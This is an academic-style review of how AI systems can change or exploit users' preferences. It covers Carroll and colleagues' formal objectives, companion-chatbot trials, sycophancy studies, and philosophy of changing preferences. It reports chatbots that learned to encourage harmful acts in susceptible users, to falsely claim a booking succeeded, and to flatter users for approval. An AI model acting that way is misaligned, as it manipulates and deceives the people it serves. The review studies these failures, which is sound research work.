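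The condition does not depend on how strongly the person objects beforehand. If natural Bob gave the first act of influence −1,000,000 instead of −100, a system would still choose to influence him if it planned far enough ahead, about 11,000 steps. The theorem does not show that short horizons prevent influence, since it gives only a sufficient condition for it. In another of the paper's examples, misleading headlines earn more immediate reward but make the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses them, while one that plans further ahead avoids them.

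### Is real-time reward at fault?

A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because he dislikes one step and enjoys all the others. If the result seems wrong, perhaps natural Bob should have given a much lower score to an event that would change the rest of his life.

Carroll and colleagues consider letting natural Bob's objection grow with the number of steps at stake, so that influence is never worthwhile. But the other Bob could then raise his own scores to make it worthwhile, natural Bob could lower his again, and the process would never settle. They also point out that a +100 from one Bob cancels a −100 from the other only if both scores are on the same scale, which nothing in the model establishes.

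Another of their examples shows the trouble with scales. A person initially scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Influence always leads to the influenced state, and inaction to the initial one. If each step is scored by her state at the time, leaving her alone for three steps earns 5 × 3 = 15, whereas influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Yet she prefers inaction in both states, and leaving her alone earns more if either state's scores are used throughout, by 15 to 5 with her initial scores and 75 to 65 with her influenced ones.

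Her influenced scores are her initial scores with 20 added to each. Because this leaves the ranking unchanged, both sets record the same preferences. The system has only made her score every option higher, without changing what she wants or giving her more of it. If the scores measured pleasure, however, the extra 20 would be a real gain, and a hedonist would say that the influence had benefited her. Carroll and colleagues side with her unanimous preference, on grounds of autonomy. Whether the system helped her therefore depends on what the scores measure, which we cannot learn by adding them up.

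Bob's case is complicated because becoming a conspiracy theorist usually means acquiring false beliefs, so someone who counts only informed preferences could disregard his later scores. Carroll and colleagues accept that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, though they think beliefs and preferences are very hard to separate in practice. But false belief cannot be the whole explanation, because Parfit's addict knows exactly what the drug does, and we may suppose that the addict who has also had the second injection knows this too.

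### The same mathematics with a different verdict

Diana is tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she does not want to be nudged. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired and will resent it. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob and the same transitions between her two states. A trainer that maximises real-time reward will therefore nudge her, just as a system maximising it for Bob will show him conspiracy theories.

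Many people who object to what happens to Bob will approve of what happens to Diana. Carroll and colleagues are more cautious about her case, since the nudging might be paternalistic and she may be entitled to an evening on the couch. But their argument requires only that the right answers could differ. The scores and the way people move between states are the same in both cases, so if it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no rule based only on those two things can be right about both.

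Carroll and colleagues imagine one model that starts at random in either story, and say that any objective must then go wrong in at least one of them. This is too strong as stated. A designer who can tell the stories apart could reward nudges to exercise and penalise conspiracy theories, though the designer would then have decided which influence is good and written that decision into the objective. Carroll and colleagues grant that such tailored objectives are easy to write for simple examples. But a social media feed may shift people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties, and they expect that nobody could write a single objective that handled every such case acceptably.

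One could also object that the model cannot distinguish the stories because it leaves out that exercise is healthy and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues answer that recording everything relevant will be very hard in practice, and that a method for learning people's evaluations could quite plausibly return the same or similar scores in both stories. They are judging what is likely in practice, as they invented both examples and have no data from real people. For an objective-list theorist, the objection seems to succeed in principle. If her list includes health and knowledge, she can add both to the state of the world and score them, and the two stories will no longer be mathematically alike.

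The preference theorist is in a harder position. Her theory allows her to use only what people want, and the model already includes what Bob and Diana want in each of their states. She could add what they want their preferences to be, which the model can express only indirectly, but a system might change that too. Or she could appeal to what they would want under better conditions, but then she would have to say which conditions are better. So a record of what people prefer at each moment, however accurate, is not enough for a formal objective to distinguish helping someone from merely changing them.

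### Making the evaluative state part of the world

A reader who knows Markov decision processes may suspect that the difficulty comes from the notation. Bob's evaluative state is a fact about the world like any other, so one could combine s and θ into a larger state, use a single reward function, and apply the ordinary theory.

Someone still has to choose that function's values. The step in which the system first influences Bob turns him from his natural state into a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob scores that step −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores it +100. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to understand the proposal. It may mean that the person's state at the start of each step determines the score, which gives −100 here and makes the proposal the same as real-time reward. Or it may leave the values unspecified, and then it doesn't determine what the system should do.

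They also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express any chosen objective. The construction puts the whole history into the state and gives a single reward at the end, equal to the value the objective assigns to that history. A designer could use it to assign zero value to a history in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, or to count only his final opinion. Because the formalism can express any objective, it provides no basis for choosing one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes from the model that alignment is underdetermined until someone makes assumptions about which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

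## Do people come to want AI systems that do not benefit them?

In one trial, people who talked to a friendly chatbot every weekday for four weeks came to want AI companionship more than those who talked to a cold one did, but their mental health and social lives were no better.

People's preferences can come to differ from their welfare in two ways. The preferences may change, as Bob's do, or they may stay the same while a system satisfies them in ways that do the person no good. To show that a system changed its users' preferences, a study has to compare what they want with what they would have wanted without the system. Showing that preferences differ from welfare requires a measure of how people are doing that does not simply record what they want. Few studies include both the comparison and a measure of this kind.

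### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing long after it stops being fun. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether chatbots that try to befriend their users can similarly keep people wanting to use them even as they enjoy them less.

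They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made the model joke, express emotions, confide in the user and claim to have had experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions by scaling the vector between −1 and +1. Users could not easily persuade the chatbot to change its manner, though they might have if it had been following a written instruction.

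The main trial had 2,028 participants, a census-matched sample of British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. Another 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and answered questions again a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

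After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They found the two about equally helpful. They also became more attached. The sadness they reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Over the same weeks, people felt increasingly less understood by the chatbot.

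At the end of the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship later than users of the relationship-avoiding ones, after adjustment for their answers at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Because the study assigned the versions at random, the difference after a month of use is good evidence that the chatbots changed what people wanted. It is not evidence of an influence incentive, because the researchers set the chatbots' manner and nobody trained the chatbots to create demand.

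A developer could still create such demand by accident. Ratings from a first conversation overstate how engaging people will find a friendly chatbot by the twentieth, so a developer who trains on those ratings will tend to make the chatbot too friendly. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 already sits at about 0.28 on their scale. Attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at 0.5, while the friendliest version put people off somewhat.

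On the summative theory, this new demand counts in the chatbot's favour if the chatbot goes on to meet it, just as the morning cravings count in favour of Parfit's injection. The researchers also used standard questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Users of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions ended the month with the same emotional health on average, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). Their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could explain. The friendlier versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

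The health result compares friendly chatbots with cold ones, not with having no chatbot. The closest substitute for a group without a chatbot is the people who had a single conversation, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Compared with that group, people who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, and people who discussed their feelings had about the same. So using a chatbot may have improved some participants' emotional health, even though making it friendlier did not.

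The claim that wanting and liking diverged is less secure. Kirk and colleagues classify 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, against 45 per cent for whom both rose. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one would lead one more person to show the first pattern. But they measure wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad to lose something without feeling driven to seek it out.

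The researchers also offered participants extra time to say goodbye. Overall, 44 per cent accepted, but the rate was not significantly higher for the relationship-seeking versions than for the relationship-avoiding ones. People still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at the twentieth conversation, so their greater demand for companionship does not show that they had come to want something they no longer liked.

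### Approval for flattery

A system can also win approval without changing anyone's preferences. Most people already like to hear that they are in the right, and a chatbot that tells them so may earn higher ratings than one that gives better advice. Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) asked 11 language models for advice and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done. The models did so about 50 per cent more often than human advisers. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

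The same researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read an AI answer that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. In the imagined disputes, sycophantic answers made people rate themselves about 2 points more in the right and about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends, on scales from 1 to 7. In the real conflicts, the differences were about 1 point and 0.5 points. Yet in both experiments people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

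Within a single session, flattery changed what people believed about a dispute and what they intended to do about it. The experiments do not show that it changed their taste for flattery, which they presumably had already, or that it left them worse off. The researchers measured willingness to make amends, and the lack of an apology may hurt the other person more than the user. Losing a friend over the quarrel would leave a user worse off on most theories of welfare, but nobody followed the participants for long enough to see whether this happened. In the real conflicts, it is also unclear who was in the wrong, since the researchers heard only one side.

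If people approve of flattery, training a chatbot on their approval should produce more of it. In an early test, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and it learned to claim that it had booked the ticket.

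Williams and colleagues then changed the setup so that only 2 per cent of the therapy users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background information and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When the researchers used another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

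A preference theorist can easily accept the booking result. The traveller wanted a ticket all along and did not get one, so the rating failed to track even the traveller's preference. The therapy users are a harder case, because they did want encouragement, at least when they gave the rating. But the researchers wrote this response into the simulation, describing the susceptible users to the simulator as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and the chatbot can identify them, but it does not measure how common they are.

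OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then available in ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI completed the release on 25 April.

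The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

The episode lasted only a few days, so it is better read as a developer being misled by existing preferences than as preferences changing. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, had not isolated the effect of the ratings and did not measure whether anyone was worse off. Users also seem to have expressed conflicting preferences. Their ratings favoured the update in the test, but within two days of the release, user feedback had helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong.

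### How often, and with whose approval?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team says a conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead the user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, the chatbot confirms a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies are spying on them. In another, it writes romantic messages that the user appears to send word for word.

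Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. A language model classified the conversations, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

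Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was also above average when there were signs that users had actually come to believe something false, but well below average when there were signs that they had made value judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values.

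This reversal occurs because the classifier often recognises a distorted judgement or action by the user's expressed regret, such as writing that a message the chatbot drafted "wasn't me". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. People who have adopted a false belief usually express no regret, because they do not know it is false. A chatbot can therefore get low ratings for harm that users notice in time, but may get high ratings for harm that goes unnoticed. The low approval may also make ratings look more reliable than they are, since the classifier will often miss users who regret something later or never mention their regret.

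Nobody knows how these users would have rated a different answer, and the study looked at each conversation in isolation, so it cannot show whether a person's preferences changed. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year to late 2025, but the study could not determine whether the cause was the models, the mix of people giving ratings or a growing willingness to confide in a chatbot. Only the last would suggest that people were coming to want something new.

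Users' approval of disempowering replies does not automatically carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the highest-scoring one from larger and larger subsets. Selecting from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This is better than the users' ratings alone would suggest, but the preference model still did little to screen out disempowering replies. Picking the best of 32 replies is also only mild optimisation, so the result may not hold under much stronger optimisation.

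### Using what one would rather be without

Social media provides evidence about time spent, which many platforms can record even when nobody gives a rating. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a randomised experiment in which some people received temporary rewards for using social media less. They kept using it less after the rewards ended, which suggests that scrolling today makes a person want to scroll more tomorrow. Others could set limits on their own future screen time, and this reduced their use substantially. Their use of the limits suggests that they did not expect to be content with the choices they would otherwise make.

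From a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Habit formation is a change in preference, whereas a self-control problem is a conflict between what someone wants at the moment of choice and what the same person wants when planning ahead. The figure of 31 per cent depends on their model, and calling the extra use a problem means siding with the person who sets the limit against the person who later wants to scroll. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) do this openly in a policy brief, where they recommend helping users to act on their long-run preferences. (The courts have taken an interest as well. As Brookings (2026), the think tank that published the brief, reports, a decision in March 2026 held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.)

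Time spent can mislead even when people have perfect self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that their answers could determine real payments. They also knew that the researchers would carry out a mass deactivation at their university if two-thirds of its students signed up. The average answers of active users were as follows:

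| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user deactivates and everyone else stays | Would need to receive $59 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The user deactivates, and researchers pay the other participants to do so too | Would need to receive $40 | Would need to receive $36 |
| The researchers deactivate all participants' accounts, including the user's | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

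A product's benefit is usually measured by the price in the top row, and by that measure 93 per cent of TikTok users benefit from it. But when the students valued a deactivation for everyone, 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users came out as worse off because the platform existed. The main reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which cause no such fear, and the value stayed positive, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the result. The version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same reversal from positive to negative welfare.

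This can happen without anyone's preferences changing, and the students need not have preferred anything bad for them. A student can consistently prefer having TikTok to being the only one without it, and prefer a campus without TikTok to both. A student's use of TikTok therefore does not show that it benefits them, because they never get to choose the campus without it. Since the researchers measure welfare by what people would pay, a preference theorist can accept the whole result. The evidence is limited because the participants were students, the deactivation would have lasted only four weeks, and some participants may have been thinking of what was good for their classmates rather than themselves. It is also unclear how far the result extends to a chatbot that someone uses alone, since giving it up does not exclude them from anything their friends are doing.

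### Users who report benefits

Many people who have AI companions say they are better off. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Participants reported better well-being, milder symptoms of mental illness and new social skills. Some felt more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit, and said it had left them less interested in romance with people.

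These reports deserve some weight because they come from people who chose a companion and often used it for months, whereas Kirk and colleagues assigned people to a few minutes a day with a chatbot they had not picked. A companion may help those who seek one out even if it does nothing for the average adult. However, Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities for people with AI companions and had no comparison group, so they cannot tell how the same people would have fared without a companion.

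A larger survey suggests how users could be satisfied while their health scores stay flat. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed answers from 467 people who used chatbots for social purposes. Those with deeper companionship reported a much stronger sense of care, closeness and belonging, but depth of companionship was only weakly associated with loneliness. A user may therefore get the closeness they want from a chatbot and still lack company in the rest of their life. The survey cannot show whether companionship produced the sense of closeness or whether people who already felt close to the chatbot sought more of its company.

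Randomised trials provide less support for either hopes or fears. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that AI companions are unusually addictive. It is consistent with the finding that friendly chatbots create more demand than cold ones, because that finding compares chatbots with each other rather than with word games. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

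*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because users interact less with other people. This association alone does not show that companionship lowers well-being, since people may also turn to a chatbot because their human relationships are already failing.

The average may also hide opposite effects on different people. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with chatbots. They concluded that the chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, which helps some people, harms others and leaves the rest much as they were. If so, a trial could find no average effect even if chatbots had changed many participants' lives. But interviews cannot show whether users' emotions would have intensified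 without the chatbot.

Better data on health would not settle every case. Someone might stop wanting a human partner after a year with a chatbot, yet be neither lonelier nor more depressed than before. An objective-list theorist who counts love between people as a good would say this person has lost something. A preference theorist would have to decide whether to go by what the person wanted before the year began or what they want now.

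## Which of a person's changing preferences should count?

Any theory that measures welfare by preferences needs a rule for people whose preferences change, like the chatbot user who no longer wants a human partner. The rule could count their present, past or future preferences, or all of them together. Philosophers often describe this as a choice between a person's different selves, meaning the same person with different preferences.

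Most changes of taste cause no difficulty. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, imagines a hedonist who plans her birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but prefers steak when the day comes. She has always ranked all combinations of meal and taste by the pleasure they would give her, so she can still compare eating fish while liking fish with eating steak while liking steak. Voorhoeve calls a ranking of situations with tastes held fixed a limited preference, and a ranking that also covers which tastes to have an extended preference. The hedonist's limited preferences changed, but her extended preferences did not. The difficulty arises only when extended preferences change, because the person then no longer has a single standard for comparing the two lives.

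Voorhoeve argues that a preference theorist who ignored extended preferences to avoid the problem would leave out too much. Part of being committed to art, or of loving someone, is wanting to go on caring about them. Someone who did not mind what he cared about would have no such commitments.

### Counting earlier or later preferences

In Voorhoeve's main example, a struggling artist could go to business school, lose his taste for art and become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. Voorhoeve uses the person's extended preferences to score each life from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A life scores 0.8 if the person would be indifferent between it and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. The artist gives 0.8 to remaining a struggling artist and 0.3 to becoming a successful banker. If he becomes a banker, he will give that life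 1. Nobody has coerced or manipulated him, and neither the artist nor the banker he could become thinks the change is bad in itself.

Suppose we judge each life the artist could lead by the preferences he would have while leading it. Becoming a banker then raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This rule is attractive because it always agrees with the person's own view of how he is doing. But it also implies that turning him into a banker would benefit him more than helping him remain an artist, which is what he wants.

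If we instead judge both lives by the preferences he has now, as an artist, becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3, as he believes it would. But once he is a banker with no wish to go back, the same rule implies that turning him into an artist again would do him good, because it still measures his welfare by values he no longer holds.

The objection to counting later preferences depends partly on how Voorhoeve sets up the scores. Comparing the artist's 0.8 with the banker's 1 assumes that the two selves' best lives are equally good. The objection to counting earlier preferences doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares two of the artist's own scores, 0.8 and 0.3.

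Parfit discusses a harder case involving earlier preferences in *Reasons and Persons*. He supposes that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Now he has no desire to be a poet. Most people would say the old ambition gives him no reason to start writing poems. Yet people who care about their own welfare usually think they should provide for desires they do not have yet. Parfit challenges them to explain why future desires should count if past ones do not.

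One answer, called concurrentism, is to count a desire only if the person has it when it comes true. This explains why poems would do the older Parfit no good, and why it makes sense to save for a retirement one does not yet look forward to. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that desire theories of this kind misjudge fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in a desire's strength. For example, if only the moment of fulfilment matters, a wish someone has had for thirty years seems to count no more than an equally strong whim. A powerful system could also easily exploit concurrentism by creating a desire just before satisfying it.

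### Judging each life by the person who leads it

A person's preferences can depend on which life they choose, as well as change over time. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives two examples. In the first, you must choose between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the fiddle professionally in Sweden, and you will come to prefer whichever you choose. In the second, you are deciding whether to marry. If you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish you were single, but if you stay single, you will wish you were married. In the terms of the title of Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015), the career choice is self-reinforcing and the marriage choice is self-frustrating.

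Counting only the preferences you actually end up with has some appeal, since nobody else's seem to matter, but it can't help you choose between lives. Under this rule, the fiddler's life is better for you only if you lead it, so you would need to know which life you were going to choose before you could work out which to choose. Hare and Hedden use the name Decision Dependence for a closely related feature of some theories, on which what you ought to do, given your beliefs, can depend on what you believe you will do. The rule would be no more use to a system making the choice for you, because you could end up a contented fiddler or a contented philosopher depending on what it chose, and the rule would support either choice afterwards.

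Bykvist thinks that the difficulty goes deeper, because two principles that look equally obvious can contradict each other. In the following case, a positive number means that a woman favours a life, a negative number means that she dislikes it, and zero means that she is indifferent to it:

| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

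Suppose a person would prefer life A to life B whichever one she led. A then seems better for her. But she would favour B while leading it and be indifferent to A while leading it, so B seems good for her and A does not. If so, A cannot be the better life.

Bykvist resolves the contradiction by giving up the principle that unanimous preference settles which life is better. He compares only how each self feels about the life it leads, which here is 0 against 6, so B is better. In his most persuasive case, a woman would detest both lives equally if she led A and love both equally if she led B. Neither self prefers one life to the other, but it would be absurd to call the lives equally good for her.

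This gives a stable answer, because which life is better no longer depends on which one she leads. But it rewards anyone who can change how people feel about their lives. Bob's scores are higher once he is a conspiracy theorist, so on Bykvist's rule he seems to fare better as one. Bykvist could reply that he considers only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic. That restriction may well exclude Bob's attitudes, but it requires a separate account of which attitudes qualify. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout a given life, and he leaves conflicts between earlier and later preferences for another occasion.

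Bykvist's rule also requires someone to know how each self would feel. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the person choosing often cannot know this. Having a first child, for example, may teach people something they could not have learned any other way and may change what they care about most. So they cannot work out beforehand how much they would value being parents. Paul suggests they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

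The couple could, however, ask other parents what parenthood is like, and an AI system could learn from far more parents than any couple could meet. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method of this kind, which assumes that people in the same evaluative state judge things alike. Such a method might supply the missing numbers, at least roughly, but it would not settle whether a couple should go by the feelings they have now or by those they would have as parents.

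### Giving every self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that all of a person's changing preferences should count. When making a decision, the person gives each option a weighted average of the values that their past, present and future selves assign to it. No self has absolute authority, but the person can give more weight to the selves that seem to matter more.

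The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that natural Bob scores inaction 10 and a conspiracy theory −100, while the other Bob scores them −100 and 100. With equal weights, inaction averages −45 and the conspiracy theory averages 0, so the system should convert Bob to the theory. Inaction scores higher only if natural Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, has the same scores, so any weights that protect Bob from conspiracy theories will also keep the trainer from getting her to exercise, unless someone decides that the two cases deserve different weights.

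One could instead weight preferences by how long the person has them, which avoids choosing the weights by hand. Voorhoeve considers someone who has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. Under this rule, evening classes in art appreciation would improve the banker's welfare, although he sees no value in them. The rule also gives a system some control over the weights, because the earlier it changes a person's preferences, the more the new ones will count.

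### Seven more objectives

Anyone who builds a system has to settle the same question in its objective. Besides real-time reward, under which the person judges each step as they are at that step, Carroll and colleagues compare seven ways of doing so:

| Objective | How it works | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The evaluations the person ends up with score every step | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can score higher by producing a more generous judge |
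| Initial reward | The evaluations the person starts with score every step | Changing the person's mind does not change the judge | The system may keep the person from changing, or change them as a side effect |
| Natural-shifts reward | The evaluations the person would probably have had by each step under inaction score that step | It allows for changes the person would have gone through anyway | It gives no credit for better evaluations than those, and influence can still pay |
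| Constrained real-time reward | The system maximises real-time reward, but the person's evaluations must develop just as they would under inaction | It rules out influence completely | It rules out welcome influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person's current evaluations score only the next step | The system does not plan to change later evaluations | Influence can pay off immediately, and the system cannot plan for anything else |
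| Privileged reward | One chosen set of evaluations scores every step | It works well if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice, and the system may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could reach must rank the policy at least as high as inaction | No self is worse off by its own standard | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward is particularly easy to exploit. A system that maximises it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if it plans only one step ahead, because Bob gives the score after he has changed. Carroll and colleagues loosely compare this to training chatbots on ratings. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so the reply can influence the rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or omitting awkward facts.

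Myopic reward does not discourage misleading headlines, because they raise the reward immediately. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer keeps deploying such a system and retraining it on the results, the system will eventually behave as if it had planned far ahead, provided its predictions are accurate enough. They acknowledge that real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly.

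Privileged reward covers any proposal that treats one set of evaluations as correct. This includes coherent extrapolated volition, which uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It also includes a weighted average of different selves' evaluations if the weights are fixed, because a fixed mixture of evaluations is itself a single set of evaluations.

### The poet

Initial reward is not a safe choice, even though it evaluates outcomes by the preferences the person had before the system did anything. Carroll and colleagues show this by adapting Parfit's example of a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

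A system that maximises initial reward will encourage Derek to write and never stop encouraging him. Suppose that ambitious Derek gives 10 to each step he spends as a poet and 0 to any other step. A hundred steps of poetry earn the system 1,000 points, against 0 for leaving him alone. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the Derek who lives those steps gives each of them −10, a total of −1,000. By serving his initial preferences, the system has caused him to lose them and become unhappy with his life. The objective doesn't limit how unhappy he could be, because it excludes the unhappy Derek's scores.

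Natural-shifts reward does no better. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system, so this reward still scores every step by ambitious Derek's preferences. Under final reward, the best policy is for the system to keep Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him. He gives up poetry, becomes ambitious again, and looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time. Under real-time reward, which goes wrong in Bob's case, the system leaves Derek alone.

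Carroll and colleagues consider making Derek a poet a failure, because they think it wrong to leave someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has. But Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and someone who thinks unconditional ambitions count could say that he got what he wanted. An objective-list theorist might add that the poems are a real achievement.

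### Lock-in

Maximising initial reward can also prevent people from changing when they otherwise would. Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his evaluations. A system that maximises initial reward will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returns to his natural state and wants it to stop, it will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist anyway. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his evaluations periodically may not help, because Bob will still be a conspiracy theorist and will ask for more of the same.

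They also describe how lock-in might occur in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook soup together. A human player works with a robot and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each time they put an onion in a pot, their taste moves halfway towards onions, and each time they deliver a plate, it moves halfway back towards plates. The player starts out enjoying only plates. A robot that maximises initial reward does best to stop them from ever using an onion, even when an onion would improve the team's score, because they might come to like it. A robot that maximises real-time reward does best to block the plates instead, because each plate of soup needs three onions, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. Both robots interfere with the player instead of waiting to see what they would choose.

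### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence without anyone having to define it. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect if evaluative state θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where π_noop is again the inaction policy. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one evaluation and at least as good by all the rest. Because the test compares each self's scores only with that same self's other scores, the selves need not share a scale.

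The test works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career, and Taylor would then prefer whichever one that was. But all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so both careers pass and the system may recommend either.

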